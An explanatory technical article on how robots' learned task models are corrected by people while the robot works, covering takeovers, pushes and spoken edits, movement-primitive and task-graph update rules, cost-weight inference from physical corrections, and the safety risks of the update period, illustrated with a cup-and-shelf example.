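# Correcting a robot's learned task model safely while the robot is working

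## What does it mean to correct a robot while it is working?

Many robots learn their tasks from people. A person performs the task or guides the robot's arm through it, and the robot stores a recording, called a demonstration. A learning program turns a set of demonstrations into a task model, which is what the robot has learned about how to do the task. Demonstrations never cover everything that can happen in a kitchen or a factory, so the robot will make mistakes, and a person nearby can often show it something better. A correction is any human input during execution that is meant to change what the robot does, now or later.

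Correcting a robot's current motion and correcting its later behavior are separate problems. An arm that yields to a push moves somewhere else immediately. Whether it goes there again on later runs depends on how a program converts the push into a change to the task model, and nobody knows whether the conversion was right until someone runs the changed model.

Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to put cups on a shelf, and someone then remounts the shelf 4 cm higher. The arm still carries the next cup towards the old height, so the cup is about to hit the shelf's front edge.

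### Four forms of task model

The form of the task model determines what exactly is wrong on Monday morning. The model may be a stored movement, which is a curve through space, with timing, that the robot replays or adapts. Lee and Ott, in *Incremental Motion Primitive Learning by Physical Coaching Using Impedance Control* (2010), call such movements motion primitives and use them because they describe general patterns of motion compactly. In the cup task, the curve ends 4 cm too low because a few numbers are wrong, and an engineer could find them.

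The task model can also be a sequence of steps: grasp the cup, carry it, lower it, let go. Each step uses a skill the robot already has. A skill that locates the shelf by camera adjusts for the extra 4 cm, so the sequence stays correct. A sequence can be wrong because it contains a step that does not belong or lacks a necessary one, such as lifting the cup clear of the edge before moving in.

A learned cost function scores possible motions, with lower scores for better ones, and a planner searches for the motion with the lowest score. (Much of the literature uses a reward function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The function might add up weighted penalties for tilting the cup and for passing close to the shelf. If the robot hits the shelf even though the planner has the shelf's true position, the weight on closeness is probably too low.

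The remaining form is a neural network policy. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and here the rule is a network with up to several billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement are called vision-language-action models. No single parameter holds the height of the shelf, so engineers can't correct it by adding 4 cm to a stored value. They have to train the network on more examples, or leave it unchanged and build something around it. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) freezes the network and stores each correction as a cost. The cost switches on only in the relevant situation and ranks the movements that the network proposes, so the robot's task model has two forms at once.

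### Why copying breaks down

Most network policies start from behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, with no further feedback. Each training example pairs what the robot sensed at some instant with what the demonstrator did. The training program adjusts the network's parameters until its output for each recorded situation is close to the demonstrator's action.

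A robot's actions determine what it senses next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the cameras deliver images unlike any in the demonstrations. The copied policy is less accurate in unfamiliar situations, so it strays into even less familiar ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how these small errors accumulate until the robot's behaviour barely resembles the expert's. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot's own actions lead it into is called covariate shift. A policy can therefore reproduce its recordings almost perfectly and still fail at the task.

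Covariate shift begins when the robot's own actions leave the cup caught on the edge of the raised shelf, hanging at an angle. Raising the shelf doesn't count as covariate shift, because the fitter did that, not the robot. No demonstrator ever jammed a cup there, so no recording shows how to free it. A person who steps in at that point supplies the missing example. The method DAgger applies this idea by collecting expert actions in the situations the learner reaches and retraining the learner on them.

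### Pushes, takeovers, words and buttons

A push is the most direct correction. The person moves the robot's arm, and the arm gives way. Some authors use the word "correction" only for this. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses it for mostly physical guidance from which the robot learns a reward function, not for input that updates a policy directly. In its wider sense, the word also covers input without physical contact.

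In a takeover, the human's commands temporarily replace the robot's. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller, steers the gripper, and lets go to return control. A takeover gives the robot a complete example of what to do, but it takes work from the operator. *FlowCorrect* (2026) argues that takeovers effectively turn the interaction into full remote operation, and relies instead on brief nudges relative to the robot's current pose.

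Spoken instructions take less effort to give but need more interpretation. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and says how it could have done better. A language model then rewrites the actions recorded before the stop, and the policy trains on the rewritten version. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) uses sentences such as "grasp the cup from the top" to edit a stored skill. Speech can also redirect a run in progress. The system in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) reached a 20% higher success rate than its starting policy on three two-armed tasks, with verbal corrections as the only extra supervision. It works only where the low-level policy can already carry out many different commands.

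A button press gives the system the least information, only that something is wrong and when. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which is about how well the robot is doing, from corrective feedback, which is about how to do better. A button press is evaluative. Its timing alone is still worth recording. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a foot pedal switches between robot and human control, and the pedal's position labels every instant of the run. The system learns from those labels when a human would step in.

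Each of these inputs can be interpreted in more than one way. If the operator pushes the cup arm up by 4 cm, she may mean that the shelf is higher now, that the arm should always keep clear of edges, or that this particular cup is tall. Bahety and colleagues point out that a recorded movement doesn't show which of its properties mattered, while a sentence alone lacks the physical detail a controller needs, so they collect both. With five to eight corrections per task, their real robot made 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

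### Origins

Interactive correction grew out of teaching by demonstration in the early 2000s. Nicolescu (2003), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration, Generalization and Practice in Human-Robot Domains*, let a wheeled robot follow a teacher around coloured cylinders and then practise the task under supervision. The teacher said "BAD" to delete a step, or "COME" and "GO" to start and end a demonstration of a missing one. If the teacher said "BAD" within ten seconds of the end of a step, the robot applied it to that step, because the teacher was assumed to be unable to react to the next one so quickly. Correction by touch followed around 2010. Argall, Sauser and Billard (2010), in *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, put touch sensors on a humanoid and used contact to shift its pose slightly while it moved. They noted that policy correction had received limited attention until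 then, and that in most earlier examples the teacher picked the right action from a short list. The same year, Lee and Ott had people refine a humanoid's stored movements by pushing it as it moved.

### The correction loop

Argall and colleagues described their procedure as a cycle of execution, correction and adaptation, repeated until the teacher is satisfied. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle to a three-billion-parameter policy on a two-armed robot. Its system, TIDE, is a good example of what happens at each stage.

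On Monday morning, the robot carries the cup towards the shelf, following its current policy. One run of the task like this is called a rollout.

The human corrects. The operator sees the cup heading for the edge, takes over, lifts it 4 cm, sets it down and lets go.

TIDE records every executed action and whether it came from the human or the policy. At the end of each run, the operator confirms whether the task succeeded, and the system discards the run if it did not. For one task, inserting a screwdriver bit, the system kept 41 runs totaling 21.6 minutes of motion, of which the human controlled 3.69%. Recordings can also capture things the teacher did not intend. When Nicolescu led her robot to a target it had missed, it learned an extra "drop" step because its gripper was empty, which met the conditions for having dropped something. This step did no harm because the robot had already put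 down its box.

TIDE changes the model by training it continuously in the background on old demonstrations and new runs. After every five successful runs, it publishes a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the network's parameters.

The robot runs the changed model, but it loads the new checkpoint only between runs, so each run uses a single version of the policy throughout. A whole session takes less than an hour.

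### The update period and its dangers

The update period is the time from the start of a correction until the changed model has been tested. In the cup example, it begins when the operator takes control and ends, at the earliest, when someone has watched the new model place cups on the raised shelf. Three dangers arise during this period.

One risk comes from the correction itself. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers of robot hands with 21 joints. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's hand is relaxed in a sensing glove, switching straight to the glove's pose makes the robot hand open and drop the drill. The paper's method passes on only the operator's movement since the moment of takeover, so an operator who keeps still doesn't move the robot hand. Compared with a direct switch, this cut the jolt by 99.8% and later grasp failures by 87.5%.

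Handing control back needs the same care, because the policy may have planned its next movements before the human changed the scene. On one robot, *I3L* (2026) discards pending plans at takeover and again at release, and holds the arm still until a new plan arrives. In another set-up, it blends the robot's command into the human's over two seconds, which makes the transition smooth but lets part of the faulty command reach the motors during that time.

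When the operator lets go of the trigger, the robot has learned nothing, and it continues the run under a model that everyone present knows is faulty. With TIDE, the same policy may meet the raised shelf in several more runs before a new checkpoint is ready, and Jiang and colleagues keep their policy fixed while they collect corrections. As a stopgap, the method of Argall and colleagues adds up the shifts from each touch and applies the total to every later pose in the run. This would get the next cup onto the shelf, but it would also hold the gripper 4 cm too high when it went back to the table for that cup, unless the teacher pushed it down again. Jiang and colleagues instead warn the operator. A headset draws the policy's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the workspace and refreshes the drawing every half second, so that an attentive person can step in before the cup reaches the edge.

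The first runs of the changed model are also risky, because training a network on a few new examples can alter its behaviour anywhere. For the cup arm, the danger is that it now releases cups 4 cm too high at another shelf, which nobody moved. *FlowDAgger* (2026) reports that a policy trained on corrections alone overfits the few corrected situations, and mixes in successful runs to preserve what already worked. The corrections themselves may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats human interventions on humanoid robots as inherently mixed in quality. Even skilful corrections can teach the wrong behaviour. Jiang and colleagues point out that a takeover that begins after the error consists partly of recovery, such as backing away from the shelf, and that a policy trained on many such takeovers starts to back away when nothing is wrong. Takeovers that came before the error reduced these needless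 recoveries about tenfold.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on this subject use "safe" to mean at least three different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest meaning of "safely" is that the robot takes no harmful action, such as hitting a person, breaking the cup or driving its arm into the shelf. To claim this, an engineer has to define what counts as harm and use a safety filter to check each command against that definition.

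Stable physical contact is a narrower property. When a person holds a moving arm, a badly designed controller can start to shake or push back harder and harder. Lee and Ott designed their controller to be passive, which means that it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received, measured relative to the movement it is following. From this they derive stability in free motion and in contact with anything that is also passive. The derivation does not cover what happens to the cups, so a stable arm can still slide one off the shelf.

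The third property is that the update causes no loss of performance, meaning that the changed model does the task at least as well as the old one on average over many runs. An average doesn't show how serious the failures are. Jiang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy (a network that generates movements by removing noise step by step) that succeeded in 70.3% of attempts on average across four tasks, against 44.0% for an earlier takeover method. These figures don't show whether the robot dropped a towel or hit the table in the other 29.7%. Small losses are also hard to detect. Gu and colleagues tested each policy with 20 runs per task, and on three of their four tasks TIDE differed by only one or two runs from a version that trained after all the data were in. If performance on the old shelf dropped by that much, the drop could easily be mistaken for chance.

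## How does a correction change a stored movement or task sequence?

The operator has lifted the cup arm by 4 cm, so the robot now has a short recorded segment that differs from the stored path. An update rule must determine how far to move the stored path, over what stretch, and whether the change applies only to this shelf or to every shelf. The options depend on the format in which the robot stores the movement. The three common formats are all movement primitives, which Lee and Ott call motion primitives.

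### Springs with adjustable weights

A dynamic movement primitive treats the movement as a spring that pulls the gripper to its goal, with an added force that bends the route. Niekum, Chitta and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, write it for one coordinate as

τ · dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + K·f(s)

Here x is the position, v the velocity, g the goal, x₀ the start, K the stiffness of the spring and D the damping, while τ sets the overall speed. A phase s replaces time and decays from 1 towards 0 during the movement. The learned part is f(s), a sum of overlapping bumps along the phase, each with its own weight. Because f(s) fades out with s, only the spring acts at the end, so the arm settles at g whatever the weights are. If the shelf is 4 cm higher, an engineer can raise g by 4 cm.

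This format has no single number that can be changed to correct a movement halfway along its path, so the correction has to change the weights of the bumps. Huang, Rozo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Kernelized Movement Primitives* that the format does not provide for via-points, which are positions that a movement has to pass through at a given moment.

Nemec, Simonič and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Policy Refinement by Recursive Regression and Kinesthetic Guidance*, do this while the operator is still holding the arm. A push along the stored path moves the arm forwards or backwards along it, at a speed that depends on the force. A push sideways bends the path. At every instant the program measures the displacement d between the arm and the stored movement, and then updates a matrix P and the weights W:

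P ← (1/λ) · (P − P xᵀx P / (λ + x P xᵀ))

W ← W + P xᵀ dᵀ Kₗ

The row vector x holds the heights of the bumps at the current phase, so the update mainly changes the weights that affect the movement where the operator is pushing. The gain Kₗ sets the speed of learning. P represents how uncertain the weights still are, and the forgetting factor λ is just below 1.

A simple example shows why forgetting is necessary. The only weight is the shelf height, P starts at 1, the gain is 1 and there is no forgetting (λ = 1). The stored height is 0.30 m, and the operator holds the arm at 0.34 m on every pass. The first three updates close a half, a third and a quarter of the remaining gap, giving heights of 0.32, 0.327 and 0.33 m. P shrinks with every reading, so by the tenth pass the operator hardly changes the stored height. A λ below 1 slows the shrinking by giving a reading from k steps ago the weight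 λᵏ. Nemec and colleagues also reset P to its starting value whenever the operator reverses direction. In this example, resetting P after every pass would give heights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.335 m.

After each reset, the program treats the stored weights as uncertain again, so a careless last pass changes them as much as a careful first one. The gain Kₗ is then the main limit on how much a bad correction changes the weights.

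The researchers tried the method on several arms. They taught one to insert a square peg into a hole, then shifted the peg in the gripper so that the insertion failed. The robot stopped when the contact force passed its limit, and the stop switched it into refinement mode. The operator reshaped the path over several passes and used the last pass to set the speed. The researchers also adapted a grinding path from one shoe to a shoe of a different shape. On an arm that was stiff in all directions, they had to lower the gain, which slowed learning. The old and new paths they show make it clear that the update runs on real hardware, but they give no success counts, so how often the corrected task succeeds is unknown.

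### Curves with a spread

A probabilistic movement primitive stores several demonstrations as a distribution over curves, with an average position and a spread for each moment and the correlations between moments. To apply a correction, the program conditions this distribution on the new point, which in effect keeps the curves that pass near it. Huang and colleagues note that a formula gives the result without a search, so the robot can use it at once. Because of the correlations, correcting one point also adjusts other parts of the path. For example, if the demonstrations that went high in the middle also finished high, raising the middle raises the end as well.

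A kernelized movement primitive keeps a list of reference points, each with a time, an average position and a variance. To find where the gripper should be at some moment, it computes

k\* (K + λΣ)⁻¹ μ

where μ stacks the average positions and Σ their variances. K expresses how close the reference points are to one another, and k\* how close they are to the requested moment. (This λ is a smoothing constant and has nothing to do with forgetting.) A point with a small variance holds the path tightly, and one with a large variance lets it drift. A correction is then one more entry in the list. *A Non-parametric Skill Representation with Soft Null Space Projectors for Fast Generalization* (2022) gives the one condition, which is that the variance of the new entry has to be small enough.

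Huang and colleagues explain that if an old entry is kept alongside a new one for the same moment, and the two have similar variances, the formula can at best produce a compromise between them. Their rule therefore replaces the nearest old entry if it is within a set threshold of the new one. Otherwise, it adds the new entry and keeps the old ones.

### How much should one correction count?

The compromise is a precision-weighted average, in which each value counts in proportion to one divided by its variance. Suppose the demonstrations put the shelf at 0.30 m with a variance of 0.0004 m², a standard deviation of 2 cm. The operator's correction is 0.34 m, and the program gives it a variance of 0.00001 m², or about 3 mm. The weights are then 2,500 and 100,000:

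(2,500 × 0.30 + 100,000 × 0.34) / 102,500 = 0.339 m

With equal variances the result would be 0.32 m, and the next cup would hit the shelf 2 cm too low.

The programmer usually picks the variance of the correction in advance, so it does not measure whether this particular correction was good. If the operator's hand had slipped upward to a height of 0.37 m, the same calculation would have given 0.368 m, and the robot would drop cups from almost 3 cm above the shelf. Giving her correction less weight does not solve the problem, because a robot that moves only halfway to the corrected height still hits the edge of the shelf when she is right.

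The variance of the demonstrations can also be misleading. If every demonstrator used the same shelf, the recorded heights might differ by only a millimetre, a variance of 0.000001 m². The correction would then move the stored height to just 0.304 m. A narrow spread counts in the formula as evidence that the height matters, but here the spread is narrow only because nobody had moved the shelf yet.

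In *Interactive incremental learning of generalizable skills with local trajectory modulation*, Knauer, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2025) taught a real robot arm to move the inner ring of a ball bearing from one box to another. All four demonstrations took place on the same table, so the model was more certain about height than it should have been. When the researchers lowered the second box, the arm hit the first one because it no longer rose high enough to clear it.

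To fix this, they let a person push the arm clear during the run. The program treated a force above 20 newtons as a deliberate correction and created via-points with a variance of 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the value in the shelf example. It stored each via-point relative to the nearest object, here the first box, so that the correction moves with the box. Over 15 arrangements of the boxes at three heights, the corrected robot succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 60% for two versions without corrections. If each arrangement was run once, that is 14 successes compared with 9.

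The same mechanism can add an object to a task. The researchers placed a camera on the bench and gave it its own list of reference points with very large variances, so it had no influence at first. The user then guided the ring past the camera and pressed a button to create via-points there. Later runs included the inspection.

Setting such a tiny variance means trusting one push completely, and Knauer and colleagues describe two consequences. Each via-point fixes the position along all three axes, even if the person only meant to change the height. In the cup task, that would pull every later cup towards the sideways position of the corrected one. A new via-point at the same place can also only replace the old one, so if two operators disagree by a centimetre, the robot uses the later correction rather than an average.

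*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) fixes part of this problem. The system tracks the person's effort separately for each axis and inserts a via-point only on the axes that the person deliberately moved. A user can also type or say "Move more to the left at the start", or drag a point on a screen. A language model interprets the sentence, but it can only choose among functions that the developers wrote and give them values within fixed bounds. The screen shows the old and new paths side by side before the arm moves, and the user can delete a via-point that looks wrong. This preview is useful during the update period because it can show that a path would take a cup through the shelf before any cup is at risk. It shows only geometry, so it can't reveal that a grip will slip. The evidence for MOMO comes from a trade-fair demonstration, with observations of which input visitors preferred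 but no success rates.

### A limit on each correction

Lee and Ott limit the size of a correction while the person is making it by surrounding the stored movement with a "refinement tube". The tube's radius at each moment is three times the variance learned from earlier examples, plus a fixed minimum. Near the stored path, the joints are stiff, so the robot follows it accurately. Farther from the path but still inside the tube, a joint resists the person's pull with a small constant torque. The resistance increases again at the edge of the tube.

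Lee and Ott tested the tube on a humanoid that had learned to wipe a window. A teacher tried to make the wiping motion larger. Without the tube, pulling on the arm also twisted the torso, and the robot would have learned the twist along with the wider wipe. With the tube, all the joints stayed close to its borders. These borders are soft, so a determined person can push through them. Lee and Ott say the method works better with a teacher who cooperates.

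After the push, their program trains the model on the new recording, with weight η, and on a movement that the old model generates, with weight 1 − η. They also call η a forgetting factor, but a higher η means faster forgetting, the opposite of λ in the work of Nemec and colleagues. In a dancing task, they used η = 0.5 for four corrections, which left the original demonstration with about 6% of the weight. When they instead trained on all five recordings equally, the original demonstration had 20% of the weight and the robot's hand stayed too high.

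If the tube allows 2 cm at the shelf, the operator can hold the arm at 0.32 m at most, and with η = 0.5 the stored height rises to about 0.31 m. She has to correct several more runs before the cup clears the edge. The recorded disagreement widens the tube with each correction, so the tube limits the size of each correction but not their total. Many small corrections can still teach the robot a badly wrong movement. The tube is also narrowest where the demonstrations agreed most, which in the cup task is at the old shelf height, where the operator needs room to correct the movement.

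### Steps, transitions and three edits

A task with several steps can be stored as a finite-state automaton, a graph whose nodes are the steps and whose edges are the permitted transitions. For the cups, the nodes are grasp, carry, lower and release. After each step, a classifier uses the current sensor readings to choose the next step from those the graph permits.

*Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, 2018) describes three kinds of edit to such a graph. Adding a node gives the robot a new step, such as lifting the cup clear of the edge. Adding an edge allows a new order of existing steps, such as going from "carry" back to "grasp" after dropping a cup. Modifying a node changes a step or the conditions for starting it, such as letting "lower" begin from a greater height.

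Niekum and colleagues showed why limiting the transitions matters. Their two-armed robot had to screw a leg into a small IKEA table, a task it had learned from eight demonstrations. When the program could choose any step at any time, all ten trials failed, mostly because it picked an unsuitable step or repeated the same one forever. An automaton built directly from the demonstrations also failed ten times, because it had merged movements that look alike but serve different purposes into single nodes. For example, a twist of the wrist during a grasp can resemble the twist that drives a screw. After the program split these nodes, the robot succeeded in seven trials. It failed whenever the leg was too far away.

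The researchers then added two corrections. One showed the robot how to grasp again after a miss, and the other showed it how to pull a distant leg closer first. It then succeeded in nine trials out of ten, and the average number of small assists per success fell from 1.86 to 1.33. These were not unaided successes, because in each assist the operator moved an object or the gripper by up to 5 cm, which is more than the whole error in the cup example. The team had also chosen some of the test positions to resemble the corrected ones. Further corrections did not fix the remaining trouble with inserting the screw. Those errors looked random, and a classifier can't learn when to use a recovery step if the error has no observable sign.

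Niekum and colleagues add corrections by segmenting all the old and new recordings again and rebuilding the graph from scratch, which can change steps that nobody corrected. Gutierrez and colleagues keep the old graph and compare candidate edits to it. They fit each candidate to all the recordings and compute a score, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the correction under the edited model. They choose the edit with the lowest score, so an edit with more parameters is chosen only if it fits the correction well enough to offset the penalty for them.

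In a simulated block-sorting task, this worked as intended. One model could grasp red blocks, but it could sort blue ones only if someone placed them in the gripper. Adding an edge from the existing grasp to the blue sorting step scored −771.55, and adding a separate grasp for blue blocks scored −380.01. The program chose the edge because it had the lower score.

The real robot did much worse. It had learned to pour from an open pitcher, and the corrections showed it how to remove a lid first. The researchers combined five recordings in different ways to make 25 data sets. The program added new nodes in all 25 cases. Four of the resulting graphs were correct, nine would have been correct with one sequence removed, and twelve were wrong, with loops where the program had confused or repeated steps.

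All four correct graphs came from the five data sets in which the initial demonstrations were the correction recordings with the lid removal trimmed off. When even one correction came from a separate recording, no graph was fully correct, because the program treated small differences in the motion as new steps. Reusing the recordings made the successful cases artificial, since no person pours exactly the same way twice.

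### State-Indexed Task Updates

Reprocessing all the recordings also keeps a person waiting. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (Gutierrez and Niekum, 2018) proposes an algorithm, State-Indexed Task Updates, that edits only the part of the graph that could apply where the correction took place. Each node in the graph has a policy for carrying out a step and an initiation classifier that determines whether the step can begin in a given state. The algorithm takes as input the last executed step, the correction cut into segments, the state in which each segment starts, and the current graph.

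Suppose the operator stops the cup arm after "carry", lifts it, and lowers the cup onto the shelf. The outer procedure runs as follows.

- Line 2 stores the last executed step, "carry", as a.
- Line 3 starts a loop over the segments, here the lift and the lowering.
- Lines 4 and 5 fetch the segment's start state and its recorded motion.
- Line 6 collects every step whose classifier accepts that state. In front of the shelf, this may be "lower" alone.
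- Line 7 calls the local update. It returns the edited graph and the step that the segment belongs to, which becomes a for the next segment.

The local update first regroups the recordings behind the collected steps and retrains the steps, so that those that do the same thing merge (line 2). It then puts the resulting steps back into the graph and reconnects them in the order the recordings passed through them (line 3). Line 4 tests whether the new segment is an instance of any of these steps.

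The lift matches nothing, so lines 5 to 13 create a node. Line 6 uses the start state of the lift as a positive example for the new classifier, and line 7 uses the start states of the steps that already follow "carry" as negative examples. Lines 8 and 9 fit the policy and the classifier, line 10 joins them into a node, and line 11 adds it to the graph. Line 12 adds an edge from "carry" to "lift", and line 13 returns the graph and the new step.

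The lowering matches an existing step, so the program goes to lines 14 to 21. Line 15 selects "lower", and line 16 adds the new start state as a positive example. Line 17 gathers negative examples from the steps that follow a (now "lift") and from the steps that follow any parent of "lower". Lines 18 and 19 update the policy and the classifier, line 20 adds an edge from "lift" to "lower", and line 21 returns the result. Read literally, line 17 also uses the start states of "lower" as negative examples for "lower" itself, because "lower" follows its own parents, so a working version would have to exclude them.

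What the robot learns depends on how the program divides the correction into segments. Gutierrez and Niekum start a new segment when the teacher names a different object as the reference for the motion. In the cup task, the shelf is the reference for both the lift and the lowering, so this rule would combine them into one segment, and the robot would learn a single "lift and lower" step. The paper allows for other ways of dividing the correction. It describes a planned experiment but reports no completed one. In the planned study, beginners would correct pouring and scooping tasks, and the number and length of their corrections would be compared with what it takes to teach the task from scratch.

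### Spoken edits

If the robot's steps already have names, a person can edit the sequence by talking. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, built a system that detects words such as "actually", "sorry" or "I mean" at the start or end of an instruction. If the robot is told to retrieve a block from the Alpha desk and then hears "Actually, use the Beta desk", it searches back through its instructions for something of the same type as "the Beta desk". It finds the Alpha desk, which is also a location, replaces it with the Beta desk, and drives there. If the speaker makes the correction while teaching a new task, the system also removes the mistaken step from the stored script, so that the robot does not go to the wrong desk first whenever it repeats the task.

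A correction may come after the robot has already changed something. In one demonstration, a robot arm had put a soda on a plate when the operator asked for a different meal. The program compared its stored facts about the plate with those the new meal required and found that the soda conflicted with them. It gave a planner the goal of a plate without a soda, and the arm took the can off before starting the new meal. This only works if the effects can be undone, so it would not work for a broken cup.

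The researchers tested whether people interpret corrections the same way the software does by giving both the same 36 written instructions, with pictures for the 30 participants. The participants' choices matched the software's in 997 of 1,080 cases. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where it is unclear whether the first move still counts. The study tested only interpretation, and no robot acted on the answers.

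A swap can also change too little. If the Beta desk has a ball on it but no block, a robot following the edited instruction still tries to fetch a block and fails. The speaker expected the object to change along with the place. Swapping a hammer for a screwdriver without changing the action leaves the robot hitting a screw with a screwdriver.

### What a local edit can break elsewhere

In a stored movement, a change at one moment bends the path before and after it. Knauer and colleagues set the width of this influence to a tenth of the movement's duration in their 2025 experiments, so a via-point at the shelf edge also shifts the approach. A wider setting gives a smoother path but spreads the correction further. For movements stored as a velocity at each position, without a clock, *Incremental motion learning with locally modulated dynamical systems* presents a correction method that keeps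 some guarantees. The method multiplies the original velocity by a matrix that rotates and scales it near the correction, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. As long as the scaling never reaches zero, the new velocity is zero only where the old one was, so the correction can't create a new place for the arm to get stuck, though it can still steer the arm into the shelf.

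Editing one part of a sequence can cause errors elsewhere in the task. Once the graph has an edge from "carry" to "lift", the new step competes with "lower" on every later run, including runs at shelves that nobody moved. The classifier for "lift" has only one positive training example. If its sensor readings do not include shelf height, it cannot distinguish the moved shelf from the others, and the robot may lift at both. Its negative examples come only from steps near the edit, so it has no training examples from the rest of the task. If a later correction adds an edge from "lift" back to "carry", the robot can alternate between these steps without ever putting the cup down.

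A program can check some of this before the arm moves. An automaton is a finite graph, so the program can list its loops and confirm that every step still has a route to "release". It should allow loops, because a robot that has missed a grasp ought to try again, but it can cap the number of repetitions. If each step's requirements and effects are also recorded, a logic-based planner can detect a sequence that releases a cup before grasping one. The system of Thierauf and colleagues already keeps such records for its actions, though it uses them to plan and to detect faults during execution. The cup sequence with its new lifting step would pass all these checks. But whether the arm lifts at the right shelf depends on the classifier, and testing that requires running the robot at both shelves.

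## How does a robot infer what a push was meant to teach?

A via-point records where the cup should have gone but not why, so it can't help at a shelf in another room. When the task model is a cost function, a push can change the criteria the planner uses to choose every later path. The program first has to infer which criterion the push was meant to correct from only the force on the arm.

In most of this work, the cost of a path ξ is a weighted sum:

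C(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each feature Φ measures one property of the path, such as how close it comes to the table, and its weight θ sets how much that property counts. Engineers usually choose the features beforehand, so the robot learns only the weights.

Many arms use impedance control, which makes them respond to a push like a damped spring and return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued that this wastes information. People often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence that the weights are wrong.

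### From a force to new weights

Their method starts by converting the push into a complete path that the person might have wanted. It bends the planned path ξ into

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹u

where u lists the person's force at each moment (zero except during the push), μ scales the bend, and the matrix A ties each point of the path to its neighbours. Suppose the path has fixed ends and three movable points between them, and A ties each point only to the next. A push that lifts the middle point by 4 cm then lifts the other two by 2 cm.

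To learn from the bent path, the program needs a model of how people push:

P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) ∝ exp(−θ·Φ(ξ′) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²)

Here θ·Φ is short for the weighted sum. According to this model, people mostly push towards paths that cost little under the weights they have in mind, and the λ term expresses their preference for small pushes. To get an exact probability, the program would have to add up this expression over every path the person could have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. An approximation around the planned path gives

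P ≈ exp(−θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²), with ΔΦ = Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)

The method also assumes that the right weights are probably near the current ones, θ₀, and a constant α sets how near. The effort term does not contain θ, so it drops out. After taking logarithms, the best new weights are those that maximise

−θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

The derivative is zero where −ΔΦ = (θ − θ₀)/α, which gives the update rule:

θ = θ₀ − αΔΦ

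If the push made a feature smaller, its weight goes up. (Bajcsy and colleagues use rewards instead of costs, so their rule has a plus sign.)

Suppose the cup robot has two features, closeness to the shelf and tilt of the cup, with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The planner can choose a low path or a high one that needs more tilting.

| Path | Closeness | Tilt | Cost before the push | Cost after the push |
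|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The robot takes the low path because its total penalty is slightly lower, and the operator pushes the arm up. The bent path has a closeness of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.2, so ΔΦ is −0.3 for closeness and +0.1 for tilt. With α = 1, the weight on closeness rises to 0.5 and the weight on tilt falls to 0.4. The high path now has the lower total penalty, so the arm switches to it in the middle of the run.

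TIDE, by contrast, loads a new checkpoint only between runs. Here the new weights are first tested while the robot is holding a cup and the operator has a hand on its arm. Engineers usually fix α in advance, just as they fix the variance of a via-point.

### Tests with people

Bajcsy and colleagues asked ten people with technical backgrounds to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or took it over a laptop. The researchers showed each participant the desired path beforehand. They compared the learning robot with one that yielded to pushes and then sprang back.

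With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm did the task better. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes seem to "fall into another mode", which is a drawback for someone standing within reach of the arm.

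The study was an easy test of the method because only one weight was wrong in each task and the robot's features always included the one that mattered.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the work and compared it in simulation with bending the path without learning. The simulated person wanted a coffee cup kept away from a laptop. With learning, the robot followed the desired path on its own after four corrections. Bending alone took more corrections because each push changed only the nearby stretch of the path. A learned weight also carries over within a task, so if a person has pushed the arm closer to one table, it will move closer to a second table too.

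The program replans the whole path from its start, not from the arm's current position. Otherwise the plan would always pass through the point where the operator is holding the arm, so she would feel no resistance and couldn't tell by touch whether the robot still needed correcting.

### One feature at a time

In the cup example, the operator only wanted more clearance, but her push also tilted the cup a little, so the robot learned to give less priority to keeping the cup level. A few more pushes like that could reduce that priority to almost nothing. Such side effects are hard to avoid when pushing an arm with seven joints.

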